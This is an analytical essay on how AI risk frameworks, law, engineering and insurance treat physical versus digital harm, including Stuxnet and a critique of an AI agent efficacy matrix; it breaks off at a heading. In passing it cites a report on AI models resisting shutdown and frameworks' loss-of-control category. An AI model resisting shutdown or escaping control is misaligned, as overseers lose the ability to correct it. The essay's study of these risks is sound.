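# Physical and Purely Digital Influence in AI Risk Frameworks

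## What risk frameworks measure and what "physical" can mean

A risk framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a scale, law or company policy that sets out which AI capabilities, systems or incidents call for safeguards or reporting. Most frameworks concern severe harm, such as harm from an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon or that its developer can no longer control. Framework writers have to decide which effects count, and some give more weight to effects on bodies and objects than to harm through software, markets or persuasion. That may be a sensible way to rank danger, but it may also leave much serious harm uncounted.

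The company policies date from late 2023, when the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI published their Responsible Scaling Policy and first Preparedness Framework, respectively, and the research organisation METR published a primer on such policies. More than a dozen developers followed after signing safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. This history comes from *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025 California's SB 53 made these voluntary policies a legal requirement for large developers.

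Developers do not put every AI risk into these policies. The Frontier Model Forum lists four features that bring a risk into scope:

1. The model adds danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already provide.
2. The harm could be severe and large in scale.
3. There is a credible path to it, even if an unlikely one.
4. It could strike at once or prove irreversible.

Nothing in that list requires a body or an object. For the second feature, the Forum counts economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars alongside severe harm to many people. The UK government's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites as a model, similarly classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. So not all frameworks favour the physical, and any that do show it in their thresholds rather than in their most general statements of purpose.

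### Three kinds of threshold

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a framework requires further safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The developer tests for this ability and, if the model has it, must add protections before release. A framework can instead set a threshold for the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because small models can be harmful and large ones benign. It can also limit the estimated risk directly, as aviation regulators do when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. AI has no comparable record of failures on which to base such estimates, and the Forum reports that most developers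 have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise.

A severity threshold is the amount of harm above which a risk falls within a framework. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets this threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses of over $1 billion, in a single incident.

An incident trigger is the set of conditions under which a developer must report an event that has already happened. Under SB 53, one such event is loss of control of a frontier model (roughly, one of the largest general-purpose models) that causes death or bodily injury. The developer has 15 days from discovery to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

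A framework can distinguish physical from digital at any of these points, and a distinction at one is little evidence of a distinction at the others. Among capability measures, the agent efficacy matrix, a scale for AI agents, ranks physical environments highest. By contrast, Google DeepMind defines harmful manipulation, one of the domains covered by its critical capability levels, without any physical element. These levels are capability thresholds linked to severe harm, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines them by working back from foreseeable paths to such harm to the minimal set of abilities a model would need. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company defines harmful manipulation as the power to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings.

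SB 53 distinguishes physical from digital harm in one provision but not in another. Its severity threshold counts property losses, including losses of intangible property, but its trigger for reporting a loss of control requires a death or an injury. Large property losses can still be reportable under a separate trigger, which covers harm from any risk that meets the law's definition of catastrophic.

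The line between physical and digital harm can also appear less deliberately. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines all three devices: tiers of model capability, a severity threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses, and a procedure for reporting incidents. OpenAI has written capability tiers for three of its four risk categories, which are cyberattack, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has none yet for the fourth, harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it. OpenAI's stated reason is that manipulation is still new as an area of systemic risk, so the lack of tiers for this mostly non-physical harm need not mean that OpenAI thinks it matters less.

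### Means, route and harm

Much of the confusion about the line comes from the word "physical" itself, which people use to answer three different questions.

"Physical" can describe the means by which an AI acts, the route from its action to the harm, or the harm itself. An AI acts by digital means when it works through code, transactions or messages, without directly controlling a robot or other machine. The route is whatever lies between the AI's action and the harm: a person's decision, a computer system, a market or a machine. Physical harm is death, injury or damage to tangible things. Non-physical harm is loss of money, data, services, privacy, sound beliefs or working institutions, without injury or tangible damage.

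Suppose an AI system sends a forged message to a hospital pharmacist, the pharmacist changes a dose, and a patient dies. The means are digital, the route is a person's decision, and the harm is physical. This is a case of "purely digital influence" because the term refers only to the means.

A system can have physical means without being a robot in the ordinary sense. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of systems that sense and act on the material world, gives the example of an adaptive traffic-management system that reads road detectors, changes the timing of signals and checks the resulting flow. This system has no single body, but it controls machines. A machine that an attacker takes over along the way is a harder case. It seems best to count it as part of the route, because the attacker started with only code. This is a convention, and someone could reasonably draw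 the line elsewhere.

With the route set aside for a moment, means and harm give four combinations:

| | Physical harm | Non-physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Digital means | Code wrecks machinery (Stuxnet) | Code destroys records |
| Physical means | A robot injures someone | A robot steals data |

Two of the cells hold the cases people expect: a robot that injures someone and code that destroys records. *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines* (Jabbour and Janapa Reddi, 2024) describes the first, which is the standard worry about autonomous machines. A system that moves a robotic arm or steers a vehicle can cause damage or injury when it makes an error. An example of the second would be a program that erases a land registry and its backups. Nobody would be hurt and no object would break, but thousands of owners would no longer be able to prove what they own.

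The other two cells don't follow the usual pairing. One covers robots that steal data, such as a cleaning machine whose camera photographs the papers on every desk it passes. That example is hypothetical, like the land registry. The other covers code that wrecks machinery, which has happened.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is malware aimed at industrial equipment, most likely at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It was not an AI system, but it belongs in the table because it shows what code can do to physical objects without a machine of its own. Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien of the security company Symantec concluded in their *Stuxnet dossier* that it was designed to rewrite the code on programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run equipment in places like pipelines and power plants, and to hide the changes from the operator.

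The fullest account of the route is *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), an assessment for the Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so the malware had to arrive on a removable drive, which staff could have carried in without knowing it was infected. The malware then took control of a particular model of Siemens processor. That processor ran frequency converters, which set the speed of the motors that spin the centrifuges, the fast-turning rotors that enrich uranium.

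In Stuxnet's code, the motors' normal frequency is 1,064 hertz. In one 15-minute sequence, Stuxnet ordered an increase to as much as 1,410 hertz. At that frequency the rotor wall moves at 443 metres per second, and the aluminium tube can withstand only about 440 to 450, so it would probably break apart. About 27 days later, a second sequence slowed the motors towards 2 hertz for 50 minutes and then returned them to normal. Each sequence also sent commands to switch off the converters' warning and safety controls.

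An earlier version of Stuxnet used a different mechanism. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), by late 2007 it could close valves in six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in a module of the plant, while controlling the monitoring system so that operators noticed nothing. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, which combines analysis of the code with information about the plant, treats an overpressure attack as the bigger and more complex of the malware's two payloads.

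In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the peak number at the plant. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but listed several doubts. This type of centrifuge often breaks anyway, at rates of up to ten percent a year. They could not confirm that Natanz used the two makes of frequency converter that the code looks for. Fifteen minutes might also be too short for a rotor to reach full speed. However, a frequency in the code supports the explanation. It is 1,064 hertz, exactly the nominal frequency that a government official had given the institute for the centrifuge in 2008, before the date by which they believed Stuxnet had entered Iran.

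The Institute for Science and International Security's *IR1 Centrifuge Performance* (2011) later stated without qualification that the malware led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported the institute's view that Iran nevertheless went on stockpiling enriched uranium. The Iran Times quoted the institute as saying that the limited damage suggests centrifuges are harder to destroy by cyberattack than commonly thought.

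The exact extent of the damage is therefore somewhat uncertain, but how the code affected the rotors is well understood. Stuxnet is good evidence that digital means can cause physical harm, but much weaker evidence that doing so is easy, because its makers had to know a lot about one particular plant.

### Which inference fails

Jabbour and Janapa Reddi divide AI agents into those with "physical agency" and those with "virtual agency", which act in digital environments. They write that the risks of virtual agency are "generally confined to non-physical harms". They infer the type of harm (the table's column) from the means (its row), so the cell for physical harm by digital means, which contains Stuxnet, would be almost empty.

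They qualify the claim with "generally", and they have in mind a narrow kind of agent, one whose actions amount to tasks such as generating text, images or music. The claim is fine for a chatbot that composes songs, but it is shaky even for text when a person can act on it. The pathogen instructions in the Forum's example are text, and if someone follows them the harm is mass death. Their category of physical agency is also broad enough to include training an agent in simulation for later use in the real world. They therefore count the later physical effects of a digital activity in that case, but not when a person acts on generated text.

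Physical means don't imply physical harm either, as the robot with the camera shows. None of this weakens the paper's case for holding AI in autonomous machines to higher safety standards, or its main recommendation that developers adopt safety scorecards for generative AI in such machines. A self-driving car can hit someone with no intermediary, which is reason enough for strict standards. The problem arises only if a framework uses this case to justify giving systems without bodies less scrutiny, on the assumption that their harms stay on the computer.

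The Shanghai survey avoids this mistake. It also separates digital agents from physical ones, but by what they act on directly. A digital agent edits files, queries databases, executes code or calls software services, and so changes information. The survey grants that these actions may have physical consequences indirectly, when an external system carries them through, so "digital" describes the agent's means and doesn't rule out physical harm. *Physical AI* still draws a practical distinction between the two kinds of agent. A simulated episode can restart from a saved state, but a spilled chemical or a broken component may be impossible to restore, so a physical agent has to plan for mistakes it cannot undo. The same difficulty of recovery applies to a chemical spill whether a robot knocked over the container or a hacker opened the valve.

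### The undercounting argument

With these distinctions in place, the argument that a physical-digital line undercounts harm can be set out in steps:

1. Some frameworks weigh physical influence more heavily than purely digital influence.
2. Purely digital influence can do harm as severe as physical influence can.
3. Being physical is not what makes a harm grave.
4. So frameworks that weigh physical influence more heavily undercount harm.

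The second premise can be true in two ways. If code can cause deaths or explosions on a large scale, then a framework that sorts risks by whether the means are physical will miss some of them, and even someone who cares only about harm to bodies and physical things should object. If the severe harm is instead a collapsed market or a corrupted election, the argument also needs the third premise, because someone who defends the line between physical and digital influence can reply that such losses, however large, are of a less serious kind.

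All three premises need testing, including the first, which is less obvious than it sounds given the billion-dollar property threshold in SB 53.

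## How engineering, law and insurance treat non-physical harm

Engineers, judges, military lawyers and insurers had to decide how to treat non-physical harm long before AI risk frameworks existed. Their answers bear on the third premise of the undercounting argument, that being physical is not what makes a harm grave. These fields mostly justify favouring physical harm on grounds other than gravity, such as the number of people who could sue or the difficulty of setting a premium. If they had favoured it because they thought it worse, that would count against the premise. Several of them have since changed where they draw the line between physical and non-physical harm.

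### Safety engineering

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, for the committees that write safety standards. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or "damage to property or the environment". It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of that harm, and safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Because both definitions depend on the definition of harm, a product that bankrupts its owner without injuring anyone or damaging property or the environment poses no safety risk under the guide.

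The guide gives no reason for covering only harm to people, property and the environment. It does tell drafters to distinguish safety from quality, which suggests that a product that merely does its job badly is a matter for quality standards.

Definitions of harm have also broadened over time. The guide's 1999 definition began with "physical injury", and Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, preserves that wording. The guide's 2014 edition dropped "physical", although its foreword does not list this among the main changes. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, did the same in 2019, a change that a column in Outsourced Pharma (2021) called subtle but very important. For example, a device that wrongly reports a cancer might now count as harmful because of the patient's mental breakdown alone. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021) from OPSS, the UK's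 product safety regulator, goes further and includes economic loss in its definition of harm.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, uses a much wider notion of loss. Leveson and Thomas (2018) write in the *STPA Handbook* that a loss "involves something of value to stakeholders". Their examples include death, property damage and pollution, as well as a failed mission, a damaged reputation and a leak of sensitive information. Anything else that stakeholders find unacceptable also counts.

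The handbook explains System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for anticipating how accidents could happen. Analysts first ask stakeholders which losses they want to prevent. They then identify hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions, and model who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback the controllers get. They use this model to work out which control actions could lead to a loss and why someone or something might take them. Apart from the choice of losses and hazards, the procedure is the same for a privacy breach as for a death, so there is no technical reason to exclude privacy breaches.

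One incident in the handbook shows how much the two definitions differ. A rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The device therefore disabled cars on moving ferries. Nobody could drive them off, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Under Guide 51, it is hard to identify any harm here unless a disabled car counts as a damaged one. Leveson and Thomas, however, treat loss of transportation as an ordinary example of a loss.

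A drawback of the open definition is that someone has to choose the stakeholders. Leveson and Thomas accept that management, government regulations or customers may define the losses. A company that defined them alone could list damage to its own reputation and omit the lost savings of people who never bought its product. As a partial remedy, the handbook has analysts write down any losses they deliberately exclude.

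*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to advanced AI and likewise starts from the outcomes that stakeholders want to avoid. It is less clear how well this works for non-physical losses. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that STPA can handle deliberate causes and business losses such as damage to reputation. But the comparison she considers most scientific is evidence about finding the causes of fires. In it, an expert team at a fertiliser plant used HAZOP, the process industry's usual method, and generated 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that contributed to a hydrogen fire.

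### Negligence and pure economic loss

Negligence law distinguishes more firmly between physical and purely financial harm. In England and most American states, a careless defendant generally does not have to pay for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. For example, someone who breaks a leg in a crash can recover lost wages, but someone who loses wages because the crash blocked the only bridge to work cannot.

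In the English case of *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), the court distinguished profit lost because of physical damage from profit lost without it. Contractors digging up a road damaged the cable that supplied a factory, and the power was off for more than 14 hours. The factory recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 profit it lost on four further melts that it had no power to carry out, even though the same mistake by the same defendant caused both losses of profit.

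Judges have defended the rule mainly on the ground that there could otherwise be too many claims. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a case about a careless audit, the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Physical damage is usually limited in extent, but financial effects spread from a factory to its suppliers, their staff and the shops where the staff spend their wages. Lord Denning also argued in *Spartan Steel* that power cuts are a risk everyone faces, and that it is better for many people to each bear a small loss than for one contractor to bear it all.

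The legal scholar William Bishop offered a different defence in 1982, that much pure economic loss is a transfer. If a careless driver blocks a road and closes one restaurant for a week, its customers eat at another. The owner's loss is real, but society loses much less than the owner does, so making the driver pay the full sum would deter too much.

Some lawyers also rank people above property and property above money. This ranking supports giving physical harm priority, but the arguments about open-ended claims and transfers don't depend on it.

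Most exceptions reflect the worry about the number of claimants. Courts are more willing to allow a claim when the claimants are few and the defendant could have known who they were. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords accepted that someone who gives careless advice can be liable to a person who reasonably relies on it. In *People Express v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), the New Jersey Supreme Court let an airline sue for business it lost when an accident at a nearby rail yard forced it to evacuate its terminal, because the railway could have foreseen harm to that particular class of victim. Other courts have been stricter. In 2019, the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes, partly because it saw no workable way to limit who could sue.

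The rule is also limited to carelessness. A fraudster has to repay the victim even if nobody was injured and no property was damaged, so the law does not treat lost money as too trivial to protect.

### The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive

Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays for damage from a defective product even if nobody proves fault. The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), a directive that replaces rules from 1985, treats software as a product, including AI systems. It gives individuals a right to compensation for only three types of damage:

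- death or personal injury, "including medically recognised damage to psychological health";
- damage to property, with some exceptions;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

The lawmakers said they included data because intangible assets are becoming more relevant and valuable. Both newer types of damage are subject to conditions. Psychological damage must be medically certified and affect the victim's general state of health. A person who can restore deleted files from a backup at no cost has not necessarily suffered a material loss. Pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination still do not trigger liability by themselves, although victims can use other laws.

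The limits produce some odd results. Suppose a defective charger burns a laptop that a photographer uses both for work and at home, and destroys the only copies of pictures used for both purposes. The directive covers the laptop, because it excludes property only if the use is exclusively professional, but it doesn't cover the pictures, because any professional use is enough to exclude data. The lawmakers base the stricter rule for data on the risk of "litigation in an excessive number of cases", which is the same worry Cardozo had, and not on how much the data matters.

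Liability also depends on how the harm is caused. A digital file that directs a 3D printer or a lathe counts as a product, but the content of an e-book does not. A developer can therefore be liable for harm from a faulty design that a machine carries out, but not for harm from faulty instructions that a reader chooses to follow. It is unclear how this distinction applies to harmful advice from a chatbot, because a chatbot is software but its output is information.

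The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the act, *Liability for defective products* (2024). It leaves a large gap for AI agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear an AI agent's losses. It also reports that the directive will make a company selling an agent under its own brand liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. EU lawmakers are still arguing over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports that a Green member used an example of physical harm to argue for stricter treatment, saying that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in a house.

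### Cyber operations in armed conflict

In the law of armed conflict, the line between physical and non-physical harm affects what soldiers may do. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary. Commanders must direct attacks only at military targets, take precautions to spare civilians, and call off any attack they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage. Operations short of an attack face looser limits, chiefly a duty to take constant care to spare civilians and their property.

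The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), written by experts at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, applies this law to cyber operations. Its definition of a cyber attack, in the list *95 rules of cyber warfare*, covers any cyber operation that one would reasonably expect to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The test is only the expected harm, so it makes no difference that the means are digital.

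Biggio and Kastelic (2026) explain in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, that lawyers have conventionally read "violence" as violent consequences. Few recorded cyber operations have had such consequences. Economic harm and loss of function in critical infrastructure are far more common, so a strict reading leaves most recorded operations outside the rules on attacks.

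The manual's experts disagreed about whether code that stops a machine without breaking it causes damage. According to their commentary, quoted in *The Law of Attack in Cyberspace*, some thought that interference with an object's function was not damage, while the majority thought it was if someone would have to replace physical components. Under the majority's test, code that shuts down a factory for a month has caused damage if the factory needs a new circuit board, but not if it only needs its software reinstalled.

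Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that mention "attack" in their published positions on cyber operations. Twelve lean towards counting loss of function as an attack, six require physical harm, and six take no clear view. Seven states say data is an "object" that the law protects, two say it is not, and two want further study.

These counts depend partly on who classifies the states. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, from the centre behind the manual, lists New Zealand with France, Germany and Japan among the states that accept loss of function. Biggio and Kastelic place New Zealand among the stricter states because it requires a loss equivalent to what a conventional weapon would cause, which they take to mean a permanent loss.

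Israel, one of the strict states, bases its view on the traditional meaning of "attack". It still counts a loss of function as an attack if it leads to physical damage, such as when cutting the power at a military airfield causes an aircraft to crash. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes the wider view. It argues that denying essential civilian data, such as medical files and tax records, the protection given to objects would leave an important gap.

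Biggio and Kastelic test the disagreement on a hypothetical operation. An army plans to release data-destroying malware into the control system of a power grid that supplies two data centres, one running military simulations and the other storing social security records. If the army expects fires in the buildings, both sides agree that the operation is an attack. If it expects only to delete data, then under the strict reading the operation is not an attack, and the commander does not have to weigh the lost social security records against the military gain.

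Besides restraining some attacks, the wider reading, which treats data as an object, can change which target a commander must choose. It makes military data a possible target in its own right. A commander who could gain a similar advantage by wrecking a building or by deleting the military files inside it may therefore have to choose deletion, because it endangers fewer civilians.

### Property insurance and the Merck litigation

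Commercial property policies typically cover "physical loss or damage". Someone can inspect and value that kind of loss for the insurer, but the phrase is hard to apply to computers, and American courts have disagreed about it. After a power cut disrupted computers at Ingram Micro, a computer distributor, a federal court in Arizona held in 2000 that physical damage included loss of use and functionality. In 2022 the Ohio Supreme Court held in *EMOI v. Owners*, a ransomware case, that software cannot suffer direct physical loss or damage because it has no physical existence.

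The drug company Merck claimed under 26 property policies after the NotPetya malware disabled much of its computer network in 2017, and it put its total losses at $1.4 billion. The litigation with its insurers did not settle whether damage to data counts as physical damage, because the policies already defined physical loss or damage to include "any destruction, distortion or corruption of any computer data, coding, program or software". As the law firm Reed Smith's *Lessons from Merck v. Ace* notes, nobody disputed that the policies covered destroyed data.

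The insurers relied instead on an exclusion for loss from "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its military or its agents. Their consultants had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind the malware, and the insurers argued that any act of ill will by a state was hostile. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey rejected that reading and held that the exclusion required military action. The exclusion therefore did not apply to an attack on a civilian accounting-software supplier and its civilian customers, whoever launched it.

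The court did not rule on who was responsible and declined to say which other cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. About $699 million of cover was still in dispute when the court ruled, and the parties settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear a further appeal. The case is good evidence that insurers can define "physical damage" to include data, but no evidence that the phrase includes data in its ordinary sense.

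The Merck judges quoted an earlier New Jersey decision, which explained that war exclusions remove liability where it is "impossible to evaluate the risks", since insurers base premiums on civilian experience. Lloyd's of London applied similar reasoning when it required its members' stand-alone cyber policies to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from March 2023. The harm from such attacks is largely non-physical, but Lloyd's required the exclusion because the losses could be more than the market could manage.

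### Which reasons carry over to AI

None of these rules excuses an injury because code caused it. European manufacturers are liable for defective software that hurts someone, and even states with the strictest definition of an attack count malware that kills as one. The rules distinguish cases by the type of harm, or sometimes by how the harm comes about, so they give little support to ranking AI systems by whether their means are physical.

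The support for ranking harms is more mixed, because much of this law exists to limit what someone pays after a loss, while an AI risk framework is supposed to prevent the loss. Courts narrow the class of claimants because a small mistake, such as cutting a cable, can lead to liability far out of proportion to the fault. In a framework about catastrophes, Cardozo's argument for limiting liability becomes an argument for prevention, because developers should be trying to avoid losses that spread to an indeterminate class of people. If no company could compensate all the victims, that is a reason to require precautions earlier. Risks that nobody can price also justify earlier precautions, because people remain exposed to them even if insurers decline to cover them.

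The worry about too many reports does apply to incident triggers, because regulators could not read them all if developers had to report every financial loss caused through an AI system. A severity threshold solves that problem by excluding small losses, without requiring anyone to decide whether a loss was physical.

Bishop's argument about transfers applies better to AI risk frameworks. A framework that adds up dollars should count wealth that disappeared separately from wealth that changed hands, and this may be a fair defence of the AI statutes that exclude falls in share value. But the argument covers only some non-physical harm, because other harm transfers nothing. When a program erases land records, nobody gains them. When a hospital cannot open its patient files for a week, much of the care its patients miss does not go to anyone else.

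The EU could leave pure economic loss out of its directive partly because victims can use other laws. An AI framework can also leave out such loss where another regime works to prevent it, as banking supervision does for some failures. A right to sue afterwards is a poor substitute if the damages would exceed the developer's assets. The law of armed conflict is the closest precedent, since it also governs decisions before the harm occurs. States with a clear view on the question favour counting loss of function as harm by two to one, but the precedent is weak because most states have not taken a position.

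The best reason for AI rules to give physical harm special treatment is probably that it is easier to prove. A death or a wrecked machine has a time and a place, and investigators can examine it. A change in what a million people believe is much harder to establish or to trace to one system. The difference is greatest for persuasion and much smaller for database deletions and payment stoppages, which usually leave a record of when they happened and how many people they affected.

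## A scale for AI agents that ranks physical environments highest

The first premise of the undercounting argument is that some frameworks weigh physical influence more heavily than purely digital influence. This clearly holds for the scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, which Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind published in April 2025 to help policymakers match oversight to the kind of agent. The scale grades AI agents from 0 to 5 on each of four properties: autonomy (how far an agent acts without outside control), efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and the generality of its skills. Only the efficacy grade gives more weight to physical influence.

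### How the efficacy score works

Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive its environment and cause changes in it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derive it from the agent's control within its environment and from how much that environment matters to human life and well-being.

They distinguish four levels of control:

- **Observation only:** the agent cannot change anything.
- **Constrained:** it has few actions, or its actions have small effects that are usually local and temporary.
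- **Intermediate:** it can make substantial, lasting changes.
- **Comprehensive:** it can reshape its environment in many respects and comes close to full control.

They sort environments by whether changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them, and what they mean for others. This gives three kinds:

- **Simulated:** a closed space, such as a game, that someone can often reset.
- **Mediated:** the agent affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its output or act on it.
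- **Physical:** the agent handles tangible objects with no person in between, and nobody can simply reset the results.

The efficacy matrix combines the two:

| | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel intend higher scores to mean more potential impact and more risk. They give E.1 to AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, because it can affect only the game. ChatGPT-3.5 gets E.2 because it can influence what people think but cannot act online. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools such as browser control, gets E.3. Waymo's self-driving car gets E.4 because it acts directly on the material world and its actions are hard or impossible to reverse.

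### What the arithmetic implies

The nine scores outside the observation row follow a simple rule. If the three higher levels of control count as 1, 2 and 3, and the environments also count as 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, then:

efficacy = control + environment − 1

Moving from a mediated to a physical environment therefore raises the score as much as one step up in control. An agent that makes small, temporary changes to objects gets E.3, the same score as one that makes substantial, lasting changes through people or one that has nearly full control of a simulation.

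The rule also caps the score of an agent that works only through people at 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. A system with almost complete control over what a whole country believed would score E.4, the same as one self-driving car. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve E.5, and the most rigorous oversight, for systems such as fully autonomous humanoid robots and controllers of critical infrastructure.

Adding the two numbers can be reasonable. If each point stood for a tenfold increase, for example, adding points would multiply control by stakes. But the step from simulated to mediated would then raise the stakes by the same factor as the step from mediated to physical. That seems wrong, because the first step moves an agent from a closed game into the real world, while the second changes how it acts on a world it could already affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel never claim that the steps are equal, so this is mainly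 a reason not to treat the scores as measurements.

The matrix also has no dimension for the size of the environment. On a literal reading, a robot arm with complete control of one workbench would score E.5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would presumably not score it that way, since they rate AlphaGo as constrained despite its mastery of Go. They also write that building agents into services with hundreds of millions of users causes "dramatic spikes in efficacy". But a scorer can count those users only by raising the level of control, and the definitions of the levels give little guidance on how to do that.

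They do suggest a more exact measure of control, called empowerment, which is an agent's capacity to influence its own future sensory inputs through its actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, they put the boundaries between constrained, intermediate and comprehensive control at 0.33 and 0.67. The measure suits robots better than chatbots. A robot's camera usually registers the box that the robot has just moved. But if a chatbot persuades someone to stop taking a medicine and never hears from that person again, the effect never reaches the chatbot's inputs, so it adds nothing to the chatbot's empowerment.

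### Direct digital action has no column

An agent that trades shares with nobody approving its orders doesn't fit the matrix's simulated, mediated or physical categories. Its environment isn't simulated, because the money is real. The exchange's computers can fill an order without any person interpreting the agent's output, so the environment isn't mediated. The agent also handles no tangible objects, so the environment isn't physical in the matrix's sense.

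The definitions fit this agent only if we stretch them. Other people trade in the market, but they don't decide whether the agent's order goes through, so they don't clearly mediate its effects. Changing what a computer stores could count as acting physically, since computers are physical objects. But then a chatbot would also act physically by lighting up a screen, and the column would no longer distinguish one system from another.

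The omission is odd because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel introduce efficacy with this kind of agent. They contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes "market transactions worth millions of dollars" by itself. They also contrast a medical AI that suggests diagnoses to a physician with one that gives treatment through connected devices. Both medical AIs fit the matrix, the first as mediated and the second as physical. The adviser that only recommends trades also fits as mediated, but the matrix has no column for the one that executes them.

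Their score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the same problem. They describe the model as acting mainly in a mediated environment but able to shape the world "more directly" through computer operations. They recognise direct digital action, but have to record it as a higher score for an agent that supposedly works through people.

Some agents mix the two kinds of action. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude could not handle the goods, but it chose what to stock and set the prices. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal's offices, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The losses were small, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents like this undermine the common regulatory assumption that an AI system's effects must pass through human users.

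Direct digital action is also common. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, examined 177,436 publicly available tools that let agents read or change outside systems. Stein classed a tool as an "action" tool if it directly modifies something, whether by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Such tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of software packages offering payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads show developers' interest in a tool but not how often agents use it, and the study doesn't cover companies' private tools. Even so, a scale for AI agents with no column for file edits and payments leaves out much of what agents now do.

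### Four systems on the scale

Four hypothetical systems show how the matrix works in practice. The levels of control are judgements, and someone else might choose differently.

| System | Control | Environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot that moves boxes in a fenced area | Constrained | Physical | E.3 |
| Trading agent that places large orders without approval | Intermediate | None fits | E.3 if mediated, E.4 if physical |
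| Chatbot that shifts the views of millions of voters | Intermediate | Mediated | E.3 |
| Targeting aid whose suggestions officers act on | Intermediate | Mediated | E.3 |

It is hard to believe that the warehouse robot deserves the same score as a system that helps officers choose what to bomb, even though the robot could kill a worker who climbed the fence. The targeting system is a problem for the matrix even if only physical harm matters, because its errors kill people. The system is digital and affects the world through a person's decision, and the matrix lowers its score for acting through a person.

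This discount is fair when an officer checks each of the targeting aid's suggestions and can catch mistakes. Connecting the aid directly to a weapon would remove that check and raise its score to E.4. But the matrix applies the same discount when the officer approves nearly everything within seconds and catches few mistakes. Human supervision also lowers the separate autonomy grade, so the officer's review may count twice in the aid's overall profile.

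The discount for mediated influence makes little sense for the chatbot, because the voter who stands between it and the election result is the person it is trying to persuade, not someone checking its work. The officer is a safeguard because he or she might stop a harm, but "mediated" also covers the voter, who is the target of the harm.

### What Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say in defence

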